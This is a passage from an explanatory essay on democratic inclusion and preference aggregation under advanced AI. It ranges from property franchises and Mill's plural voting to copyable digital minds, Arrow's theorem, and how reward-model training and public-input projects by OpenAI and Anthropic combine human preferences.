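However, due consideration is worth little if nobody can insist on it. The Kenyan worker would depend on the goodwill of American voters, just as people might come to depend on the goodwill of whoever controls AI. Treaties, international courts and taxes such as the token tax could give her country some leverage without giving her a vote in American elections. That leverage would probably be too weak, because countries with the best AI would need other countries' workers and products less.

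### Earning a say

Many past electorates were based on a different idea, that people should earn their say by owning property or paying taxes. From 1430 until 1832, voters in English county elections needed freehold land worth at least 40 shillings a year. During the army debates at Putney in 1647, Henry Ireton defended such rules by arguing that only people with a permanent stake in the country should choose its lawmakers. Thomas Rainsborough answered that the poorest man in England had a life to live as the greatest did, and should not have to obey a government he had no voice in choosing.

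Defenders of property requirements also feared that landlords and employers would tell poor people how to vote, and that a poor majority would seize the property of the rich. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia let nearly all adult men vote but divided them into three classes by the tax they paid. In each district, the largest taxpayers, who together paid a third of all direct taxes, formed the top class. The men who paid the next third formed the middle class, and the rest formed the bottom class. Each class chose the same number of electors. At first, the top class held about 5 percent of voters and the bottom class about 83 percent, so a vote in the top class counted for roughly 17 times as much as one in the bottom class.

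A modern version of the argument might compare a state to a company, whose shareholders vote in proportion to their investment. But unhappy shareholders can sell their shares, and a company cannot put anyone in prison. The secret ballot largely removes the worry about landlords. The fear for property is more reasonable, but a constitution can protect property without taking away anyone's vote.

The argument that political say should depend on having a stake also favors property owners less than its defenders hoped, because people without property can have the most to lose. An investor can move her money to another country, while someone who lives on a state payment might have nowhere else to go. In Bowman's collection, Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues that exiles can have a legitimate say in their homeland's politics because they still have a stake in its future, which on her account does not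 require property.

Contribution is also hard to measure fairly, because incomes depend on the laws that voters are supposed to decide. An AI company's profits rely on courts, patents and power lines, and on the writing of millions of people that was used to train its models. A parent who looks after her children at home contributes a good deal without being paid.

The economy of 100 people shows what the principle would mean if human work lost its value. Suppose each unit of income carried one vote. With a labour share of 60 percent, the 90 people without capital would have 54 of the 100 votes and could pass a tax on capital. With a labour share of 5 percent, they would have 4.5 votes, losing their majority when they most needed it. If votes instead went to whoever did the work, most would go to machines, which in practice would probably mean their owners.

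Living on state payments could become a reason to lose the vote. Until 1918, Britain disqualified people who received poor relief. The philosopher John Stuart Mill supported this rule because he thought people who could not support themselves by working had no right to help themselves to other people's money. If AI did most valued work, his reasoning would exclude a large part of the population. States might already have less reason to serve people they did not need, and a franchise based on contribution would make it a principle that those people's preferences count for less.

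### Equal status and equal votes

The main alternative is to base votes on equal moral status. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) explain that a being has moral status if it or its interests matter for its own sake. A person's status does not fall when a machine learns to do her job, just as a severely disabled person who has never worked matters no less than anyone else.

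Equal status doesn't by itself justify equal votes, because a wise guardian could give everyone's interests equal weight without letting anyone vote. The argument needs two more premises. The first is that people disagree about what is good for them, and anyone with the power to decide tends to overrate her own interests and misunderstand lives unlike her own. The second is that citizens can check whether their votes count equally, but can't see whether a ruler has weighed their interests fairly.

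Children are the hardest case for this view. They have the same moral status as adults and will live longest with the results of an election, yet almost everyone thinks that a four-year-old should not vote. So voting must also require some competence. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* treats the competence a voter needs as a separate boundary problem, alongside the question of beings who cannot take part at all. Most countries set this standard so low that nearly all adults meet it without being tested. Children are also excluded only until they grow up.

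### Rule by the knowledgeable

Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, including women, but thought better-educated people should have more than one. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He hoped this would improve decisions and stop a poorly educated majority from passing laws only for its own benefit. He opposed extra votes for wealth itself, and wanted to limit the extra votes for education so that educated people could not outvote everyone else for their own advantage.

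In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent political decisions, just as a defendant has a right to a jury that understands the evidence. One vote almost never changes a result, so most voters have little reason to learn about politics and know little about it. Brennan considers several remedies, including an exam for voters, extra votes for people who pass one, and surveys that estimate what the public would want if it were better informed.

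David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by the knowledgeable, had already replied to such arguments in 2008. He accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them authority. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, yet she can't force him to eat it. He argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

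His other objection is that any test of knowledge may select a group with its own biases. Suppose nine of the ten owners in the 100-person economy pass the exam, but only 27 of the other 90 people do, because they had less time and money to study. The owners' share of the votes would rise from 10 to 25 percent. The voters would be better informed on average, but they might make worse decisions about people unlike themselves.

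Brennan replies that most voters try to choose what is good for their country, not just for themselves. He also points out that democracy needs a justification too, because it gives voters power over people who never agreed to it. That is fair, but an equal vote is easier to justify to someone who loses, because she does not have to accept that her opponents are her superiors.

If AI did most valued work, few people would have the occupations that Mill used as evidence of good judgement, and AI systems might do better than any person in Brennan's exam. Brennan's case for competent decisions could then become a case for letting machines decide, though Estlund's reply would apply to a machine as much as to a doctor. AI could also weaken the case for an exam. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it could help ordinary citizens assess complicated issues with little effort. If so, a country could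 have informed voters without giving up equal votes, although those voters would need advisers that did not try to steer them.

### Applying the principles

The table shows who would get some say in a country's laws under each view. It leaves out competence, which the later cases cover.

| | Nationality | Must obey | Affected | Contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen living on state payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
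| Foreigner who has settled and works | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker abroad who loses her job to the country's AI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Person born in 2100 | Probably | Later | Yes | Not yet |
| Farm animal | No | Not in the usual sense | Yes | Yes |
| Digital mind | Unclear | If laws bind it | If it has interests | Yes |

The last column gives another reason not to base votes on contribution. That standard would include a dairy cow, which produces milk people will pay for, and exclude a citizen whose job a machine has taken.

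### Future people and animals

People born in 2100 can't vote now, but present decisions about AI could affect them more than anyone alive. Arrhenius discusses letting "guardian angels" vote in the interests of future people. One difficulty is that future people could far outnumber the living. If a country represented the next 20 generations, each as large as the present population, living people would have less than 5 percent of the votes.

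Present decisions also affect who will exist. Suppose a policy would make 100 living people somewhat worse off but lead to the birth of 1,000 people whose lives were just worth living. Guardians voting on behalf of those 1,000 possible people would support the policy. Arrhenius found that some versions of the all-affected principle, combined with such guardians, lead to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Many supporters of democracy would reject that theory, particularly if it meant choosing a huge population with poor lives over a smaller and happier one.

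A weaker form of representation avoids both difficulties. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot veto anything. This makes officials consider future people without giving those people votes that could outnumber the votes of the living. However, officials do not have to follow the recommendations.

Laws on farming affect almost everything about farmed animals' lives, but the animals cannot understand those laws or vote on them. Farmers slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year, so if human guardians cast a vote for each one, those votes would far outnumber everyone else's. The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka have proposed treating domesticated animals as members of the political community, with people to represent them. The Netherlands has a modest version of this in the Party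 for the Animals, which has held seats in parliament since 2006. But the party's power comes entirely from human voters, so the animals' interests carry weight only as far as people care about them.

Abizadeh distinguishes between taking someone's interests into account and letting her take part in the decision. Future people and animals can only have their interests taken into account. Most adults can also take part, and they would lose that if they were given a guardian instead of a vote.

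### Minds that can be copied

Digital minds might be able to take part. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machine minds that have conscious experiences, wants and the ability to reason and make decisions. Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, Beckman and Rosenberg (2022) found that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes AI as such. But they think an AI system would also need to be able to act as an agent and have interests that matter morally, and they are uncertain whether any AI system will ever meet these conditions.

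Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles for avoiding prejudice against digital minds. If two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, their moral status should not differ because of what they are made of or how they came into existence. On this view, a digital mind with the same abilities and conscious experience as a human citizen would matter as much as she does.

It would then be hard to refuse digital minds equal votes, but they can multiply much faster than people. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and one AI system runs as 200 million copies. With one vote per copy, the copies would have two-thirds of the votes. They could decide who receives state payments and who may own what, and they could repeal laws that reserved property for people.

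The copies might not need to exist for long. If running one costs $2 an hour, running as many copies as there are human voters for an hour would cost $200 million, slightly less than the two AI-funded political networks raised for the 2026 elections. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

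Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably limit births. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require them to share their votes with their duplicates. If people would accept such rules for humans, applying similar ones to digital minds would not be mere prejudice. The table compares several remedies, including some that they do not propose.

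| Rule | Human share of votes | Cost in equality |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 33% | Whoever can afford the most copies controls elections |
| No votes for digital minds | 100% | Some minds may have equal moral status and no say |
| All copies share one vote | Almost 100% | Each copy has one 200-millionth of a vote |
| Limit of 10 million copies | 91% | Digital minds cannot reproduce freely |
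| Half of all votes reserved for people | 50% | A copy's vote counts half as much as a person's |
| Copies designed to support human rights | 33% | The designers choose what most voters want |

Excluding all digital minds fails the test, because nobody would accept excluding a group of humans in the same way. Exclusion would be justified only if digital minds lacked moral status or the competence to vote. Shulman and Bostrom compare privileging humans with doctrines of racial supremacy, though they note that many digital minds would differ greatly from people and might have different needs.

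A shared vote seems fair when the copies have just started and all think alike. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person. After ten years of different experiences, two copies might disagree about most things, and one shared vote would not represent either of them well. A country could give each copy its own vote after 18 years, as it does with people. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would gain 18 years of experience in less than a week. Even if the law counted calendar years, the rule would only delay the copies becoming a majority of voters.

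Limits on copying preserve equal votes among existing minds, which is a strong point in their favour. But they disadvantage minds that want to reproduce and anyone who would benefit from the copies' work. A contributor to the forum discussion *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* makes this objection about "ems", human minds that run on computers. Copies would be so useful that giving each one a vote would lead either to a severe restriction on copying or to a huge majority of copies without votes. A limit would also require governments to inspect private computers, and a country with a strict limit might fall behind its rivals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting the political power of illegal copies, which would at least remove one reason for making them.

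Reserving half the votes for people would let them block a law that all the copies supported, provided they voted together. Lebanon similarly divides the seats in its parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. Such arrangements can help groups that fear each other share a state, but they are hard to revise when the groups' numbers change. If the 200 million copies became 20 billion, each copy's vote would count for one two-hundredth of a person's.

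The last remedy keeps votes equal but controls what the new voters want. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a large majority made up of contented digital minds might reliably uphold protections for people. They compare this to the way societies protect groups with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They recognise that designing a mind to consent may be wrong, as it might be wrong for parents to choose a child's genes to make her obedient. But they argue that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and that these need not conflict with any hidden wishes.

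That answers part of the moral worry but leaves a political one. If a company chooses what 200 million voters want, their votes limit the company no more than if it had completely changed their minds. The remedy would be safer if many independent groups had to approve the design and no company could alter it alone.

Political equality could also conflict with the aim of doing the most good. Some digital minds might be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do. A utilitarian might want to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom propose giving digital minds 99.99 percent of resources and people 0.01 percent. This split would be almost as good by the utilitarian's standard, and digital minds might create so much wealth that people would still get over 90 percent of what they could have hoped for. The split would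 also be an extreme case of relative disempowerment. Without enough votes or some other means of enforcement, people would have to trust the digital minds to leave them their share.

Limiting copying while keeping votes equal seems to sacrifice the least equality, if governments can enforce the limit. The order matters because of the boundary problem. If copies get the vote before there is a limit, they will help decide whether to have one, and they could already be the majority. If people choose the limit first, they will have the same reason to set it too low that Britain's middle class had to deny workers the vote.

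## Which preferences should count, and how to combine them

After a country decides who can vote, it still has to decide what to do with voters' preferences. Some rest on mistakes, some are cruel, and many conflict. A company that trains an AI system on people's opinions has the same problem.

### The case for adding up satisfaction

Preference utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it satisfies people's preferences more in total. The economist John Harsanyi gives one of its best-known defences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He rejects the older utilitarian idea that only pleasure and pain matter, because people often care more about solving a problem or winning a game than about the feeling it gives them. He thinks the only final test of what is good for someone is her own wants.

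He derives the adding-up from three assumptions that do not mention it:

1. Each person's own preferences are rational.
2. The moral preferences of an impartial observer are rational too.
3. If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the observer prefers A.

A rational person in this sense ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. Harsanyi proved that the observer must then judge society by

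W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where each U is one person's utility and each a is a positive weight. If the observer also treats everyone equally, the weights are all the same.

A coin toss shows why these assumptions lead to a sum. Suppose that on heads Ann gets 10 units of utility and Bob gets none, and on tails the reverse. Each expects 5 units, so each is indifferent between the toss and getting 5 units for certain. The observer should then be indifferent too, which slightly extends the third assumption. Because she is rational, she values the toss at the average of its two results, and because she treats Ann and Bob alike, she values those results equally. So an outcome where one of them has 10 units and the other has none must be exactly as good as one where both have 5.

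People who care about equality can object that it matters whether Ann and Bob each had a fair chance, or that a society should be more cautious about risk than its members are. In his other argument, Harsanyi considers which society someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. John Rawls later used a very similar thought experiment but concluded that people would protect the worst-off position. Under Rawls's rule, a society where everyone has 11 units is better than one where 99 people have 50 and one has 10. Harsanyi calls the rule "highly irrational", and in this example it does seem too cautious.

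The sum also requires a common scale. Harsanyi measures utility by the gambles people accept. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about winning as about losing his $5. Critics object that he may just like gambling. Harsanyi answers that the risks people take are evidence of how much they want something, as when a person risks her life to escape a dictatorship that has barred her from university. But a more timid person might want an education just as much and not take the risk.

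We also cannot tell from gambles whether Ann's 10 units equal Bob's. Harsanyi relies on empathy to compare them. We imagine having the other person's tastes, upbringing and circumstances, and assume that people otherwise react to things in much the same way. He admits nobody can test this assumption, but points out that we already rely on it when we suppose other people have feelings at all. Empathy would be a much weaker guide to digital minds, which might react quite differently from people.

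### Where preferences are a poor guide

A woman who has adjusted to a hard life may no longer want a job or a say in politics. If well-being is judged by whether people's preferences are satisfied, she is doing well, and money spent on her would do more good elsewhere. By the same standard, people who stopped minding their loss of influence to AI would have lost nothing.

Expensive tastes cause a different problem. Suppose a $10 bottle of wine satisfies Ann as much as a $50 bottle satisfies Ben, who has spent years training his palate. A government would have to spend five times as much on Ben to satisfy them equally, but if it wanted the most satisfaction for its money, it would buy wine for five people like Ann and none for Ben. Leaving Ben without wine seems fine. But if only preferences count, the same reasoning could deny a wheelchair to a disabled person who needs five times as much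 money as other people to be equally satisfied, because preferences alone don't distinguish the two cases.

If preferences are simply added up, a cruel preference can outweigh the harm to its victim when enough people share it. If 10,000 people would each gain one unit from watching a man suffer, and he would lose 5,000, the total is higher if he suffers.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also worried about what he called external preferences, which are preferences about what other people have. Personal preferences are about what a person has or does herself. Suppose 50 people in a town want a theatre to go to, 40 want a pool to swim in, and 15 never swim but vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 55 votes to 50. Dworkin would object that the swimmers' wishes counted for more because other people think highly of them. The result would be the same if the 15 voted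 for the pool because they despised people who go to the theatre.

Ignoring every external preference would be drastic, however, because it would exclude a mother's hopes for her son and most people's opinions about justice. A narrower conclusion is that external preferences may be poor evidence of what benefits the people who hold them, even if they deserve consideration as opinions about what is right. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example in which someone meets a sick stranger, wants him to recover, and forgets about him. Years later the stranger recovers, but it is hard to believe that this makes the other person's life go better.

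### Correcting and laundering preferences

Harsanyi would count a person's "true" preferences, the ones she would have with full information, careful reasoning and a good state of mind for choosing. This corrects mistakes, but it may not change the preferences of a woman who has resigned herself to prospects she accurately judges to be poor, or those of a well-informed sadist.

Harsanyi also excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else.

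This exclusion conflicts with the third assumption of his proof. Suppose two brothers hate each other so much that each would rather see their inheritance burn than let the other have half. A trustee who ignores their spite will divide the money, but the assumption forbids choosing what both brothers rank lower. Harsanyi could apply the assumption only to the preferences left after the exclusions, but it would then depend on a disputed view about which preferences are bad.

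Excluding envy could also be dangerous in politics. If most people lived on state payments while a few owned the machines, the owners could describe any demand to tax their wealth as envy and ask the government to disregard it.

Goodin calls this filtering "laundering", and he looks for reasons to do it within people's own preferences. A smoker who wishes she did not crave cigarettes has indicated which of her preferences she would rather act on. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt has other plans that depend on staying alive. People might also agree to give up their wishes to meddle in one another's lives if everyone else does the same.

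Public debate can do some of the laundering without an official deciding which preferences to ignore. Goodin cites observers of Thai village meetings, who found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that concern for the community mattered more to them as the discussion went on. A selfish proposal is presumably hard to defend in front of the neighbours who would pay for it.

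His argument about sadists is less convincing. He claims that sadists enjoy humiliating people only because society recognises their victims' dignity, and so they implicitly want public policy to uphold it. That may be true of some sadists, but the case for protecting their victims should not depend on it.

Goodin also thinks officials can judge people's interests better than the people themselves on some matters, such as small risks and the distant future. Officials have no personal stake in the choice, and voters can remove them if they go too far. But if AI made a government less dependent on its people and elections no longer constrained officials, they could launder away any preference they found inconvenient.

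### Urgency and rights

Another approach is to compare how urgent people's claims are instead of how strongly they want things. In *Preference and urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Even so, other people have a stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build the monument.

Judging claims by urgency works better in several of the earlier cases. The resigned woman still needs an income even though she has stopped hoping for one, and a wheelchair is more urgent than good wine. But somebody has to decide what is urgent, and the believer will say that the monument is. Scanlon himself found the reasons for using such an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. People of different faiths and cultures probably agree more about the importance of food, shelter and safety than about what comes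 next. If so, urgency is a better guide to setting a minimum income than to spending the rest.

Rights instead forbid some results, however large the total on the other side. A right against torture forbids torturing someone for an audience, whether 10,000 people want to watch or 10 million. Dworkin defended rights partly because they block decisions that external preferences are likely to have produced. Goodin objects that a state insults the victim by counting the sadists' pleasure at all, even if a right then prevents the torture. He may be right, but a court can much more easily find out whether guards tortured a prisoner than whether legislators gave weight to a cruel wish.

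Most people would let a right give way if enough were at stake, as when a government confines people to stop an epidemic. A theory of rights therefore still needs a way to compare claims. It can protect the man in the show and still leave open whether a town should build a theatre or a pool.

### When majorities contradict themselves

A social choice rule turns many individuals' preferences into one collective ranking or decision. The Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that majority voting, the most obvious such rule, can contradict itself. Suppose three voters must decide what to do with the income from a public fund.

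| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cash payments | Schools | Saving |
| Bob | Schools | Saving | Cash payments |
| Cal | Saving | Cash payments | Schools |

Ann and Cal prefer cash to schools, Ann and Bob prefer schools to saving, and Bob and Cal prefer saving to cash. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so whichever is chosen, a majority would prefer another.

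The order of voting then decides the result. If the three vote on cash against schools and then on the winner against saving, saving wins. If they begin with schools against saving, cash wins. Whoever sets the agenda can make any option win by introducing it last.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters (at least two), no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

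- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
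- There is no dictator, a voter whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

Majority voting fails the test of consistency, and the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, fails the test of independence. Suppose five people are judging a chatbot's answers to a question. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Answer B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B wins. But without C, which nobody ranked first, A would have beaten B by three votes to two.

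Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie along a single scale, such as a tax rate, and each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then wins. Debate might help prevent cycles by getting people to agree on what the scale is, even if they still disagree about which point on it is best.

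Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings. It doesn't apply to Harsanyi's sum, which uses how much each person gains or loses, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Anyone who accepts such comparisons has to find a way to measure the gains and losses, while rejecting them as meaningless requires giving up one of Arrow's conditions.

### Unanimity against a private sphere

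Amartya Sen, another economist, showed in 1970 that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting people decide even one private matter each. In his example, two men might read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then a scandalous novel.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
| The other man | The prude reads it | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

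A prude would most like nobody to read a shocking book, but he would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. His neighbour would like to read it, but would like even more for the prude to read it and be shocked. Suppose each man's preference decides whether he himself reads the book. Then nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. The neighbour reading it therefore ranks highest, even though both men would rather that the prude read it instead.

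The conflict disappears if society ignores each man's preference about what the other reads. The trustee did the same with the brothers, and both solutions have the drawback of overriding something everyone wants.

The two men could also make a deal in which the prude reads the book and his neighbour does not. AI delegates might easily arrange thousands of such deals. But to enforce this one, somebody would have to monitor what the two men read at home. A society that cares about privacy has a good reason not to do that, even if both men ask for it.

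### Money, votes and intensity

Preferences also need weights. Suppose a town of ten people must choose a use for one plot of land, and each resident cares about only one of three options. Everyone would pay $200 for a unit of benefit except a rich landowner, who would pay $10,000.

| Option | Who wants it | Votes | Total benefit | Total they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Six walkers, gaining 2 units each | 6 | 12 | $2,400 |
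| Clinic | Three patients, gaining 8 units each | 3 | 24 | $4,800 |
| Data centre | One landowner, gaining 5 units | 1 | 5 | $50,000 |

The park wins if everyone has one vote, the clinic wins if the town counts how much people gain, and the data centre wins if the land goes to the highest bidder.

The landowner outbids the patients because a dollar matters less to him, although he would gain less from winning than any one patient would gain from the clinic. If he would pay only $200 per unit of benefit, as everyone else would, he would bid $1,000 and the clinic would win. Bids measure how strongly people want something reasonably well when those people have similar wealth. They would become a worse measure if incomes from work fell and ownership stayed concentrated.

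Counting intensity seems attractive here only because the table shows how much each person cares. If the town asked people instead, each walker could claim to gain 9 units, and the park would win with 54. Quadratic voting is meant to prevent this by giving everyone the same budget of credits to spend across many decisions. One vote on a decision takes 1 credit, two votes take 4, and ten votes take 100. If the patients each spend 100 credits on the clinic, together they get 30 votes. If the walkers care about other things too and spend 16 credits each on the park, they get 24. The landowner gets only 10 votes for 100 credits, however rich he is.

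This still favours people with a single concern. A patient who also needs better housing and a safer street has to divide her credits, and may lose on all three. The budget measures how much an issue matters to her compared with her other problems, so it does not show that she has more problems than the landowner.

Giving each person one vote ignores how strongly people feel, but the count is easy to check and it is hard to gain influence by exaggerating. That makes it a sensible default for choosing governments. Rights and a guaranteed minimum can protect minorities like the patients, who would otherwise be outvoted even when they have more at stake than the majority.

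### What an AI system should aim at

People who build AI systems face all of these disputes, starting with what a system should aim at. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose a man instructs his AI assistant to order cigarettes, presumably intending to get his usual brand. His past purchases reveal a preference for smoking. If he thought it over carefully, he might prefer to quit, which would be in his interest. If he smokes next to a child with asthma, the order also raises a question of values.

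Gabriel thinks designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true morality and build it in. He considers principles that different traditions already share, those people would choose without knowing their place in society, and those that come out of a social choice procedure. Such principles seem a better aim for a system with hundreds of millions of users than any single moral theory. But people also disagree about what is fair, as Harsanyi and Rawls did even though they began from nearly the same thought experiment.

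Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should use social choice theory to handle such disagreement. Developers already combine preferences, often without describing it that way. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer z is

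1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is the score. It treats people as if they shared one scale of quality and differed only by chance.

In their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that when people really disagree, the method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, given unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. It therefore favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may be what a company wants from a general assistant, though critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness.

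The method also has the weakness shown by the five judges. Chatbots easily produce many paraphrases of the same answer. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, adding it to the comparisons can make B beat A, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The result then depends partly on how many paraphrases the developers happened to collect.

Many developers also simplify the data before training by replacing each split judgement with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Among the five judges, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so the simplification changes the winner from B, under the Borda count, to A.

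Training can then turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised case, the chatbot's chance of giving an answer is proportional to its chance before this training multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers push towards high scores. If A and B begin equally likely and B's score is 0.4 higher, then with β at 1 the chatbot gives B about 1.5 times as often as A. With β at 10, it gives B about 55 times as often, so people who prefer A will rarely see it.

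Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target altogether. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that some values may be impossible to compare on a common scale. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people with a stake in them have agreed on. A good doctor, for example, follows rules about consent, honesty and harm that patients and doctors can both accept, rather than simply maximising her patient's preferences or the public's.

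This explains better than preference satisfaction does why an assistant should refuse to help one user torment another. But we still need a social choice rule. Patients, doctors and insurers may want different standards for a medical AI system, and if they cannot agree, somebody has to decide which standards to use.

### Asking the public about a model's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare public opinion with the company's published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. All could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot requests on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained the ranking. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

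People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate support for the written rules, because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences and may have relied on those preferences to interpret vague passages.

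OpenAI made the final decisions. Its researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or practicality. The company had also chosen the requests, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Giving the reviewers discretion made some sense, because participants ranked answers to individual requests and had little occasion to consider whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate voters on a large scale.

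Participants also rated what a good answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used these ratings to score answers from OpenAI's models. In the fuller version of their method, each criterion that an answer meets adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼.

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 4, it adds 4 × 2 = 8 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 8 also adds 8 points, so one person with a strong wish counts as much as 16 people with moderate ones. If the researchers had added up the ratings instead, the 16 people's criterion would have added 64 points and the one person's 8. Hitzig and colleagues say that other ways of combining the ratings would give different scores, and they released the data so that others could try them.

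They tested the scores by asking people to rank new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75 percent of comparisons. A model that followed the scores would therefore please the group more reliably than it would please any particular member. A shorter version of the method keeps at most four popular, compatible criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues note that it often reflects participants' dominant views.

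Anthropic (2023) asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the company used to write a list of 75 principles. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, criticises Anthropic's later constitution for its Claude models because the company still decides. It argues that legislatures and treaties should settle questions such as whether AI may pick bombing targets, and that a very thorough company document can make such questions look already settled.

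OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public input as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. The 80 percent figure shows that the rules mostly gave participants what they wanted, and their views had some effect, as the changes OpenAI adopted show. But no participant could have forced OpenAI to change a rule it wanted to keep. A law could give a public body the final decision on a few high-stakes matters, such as political persuasion and the use of force, and leave an assistant's tone and style to companies and their users.
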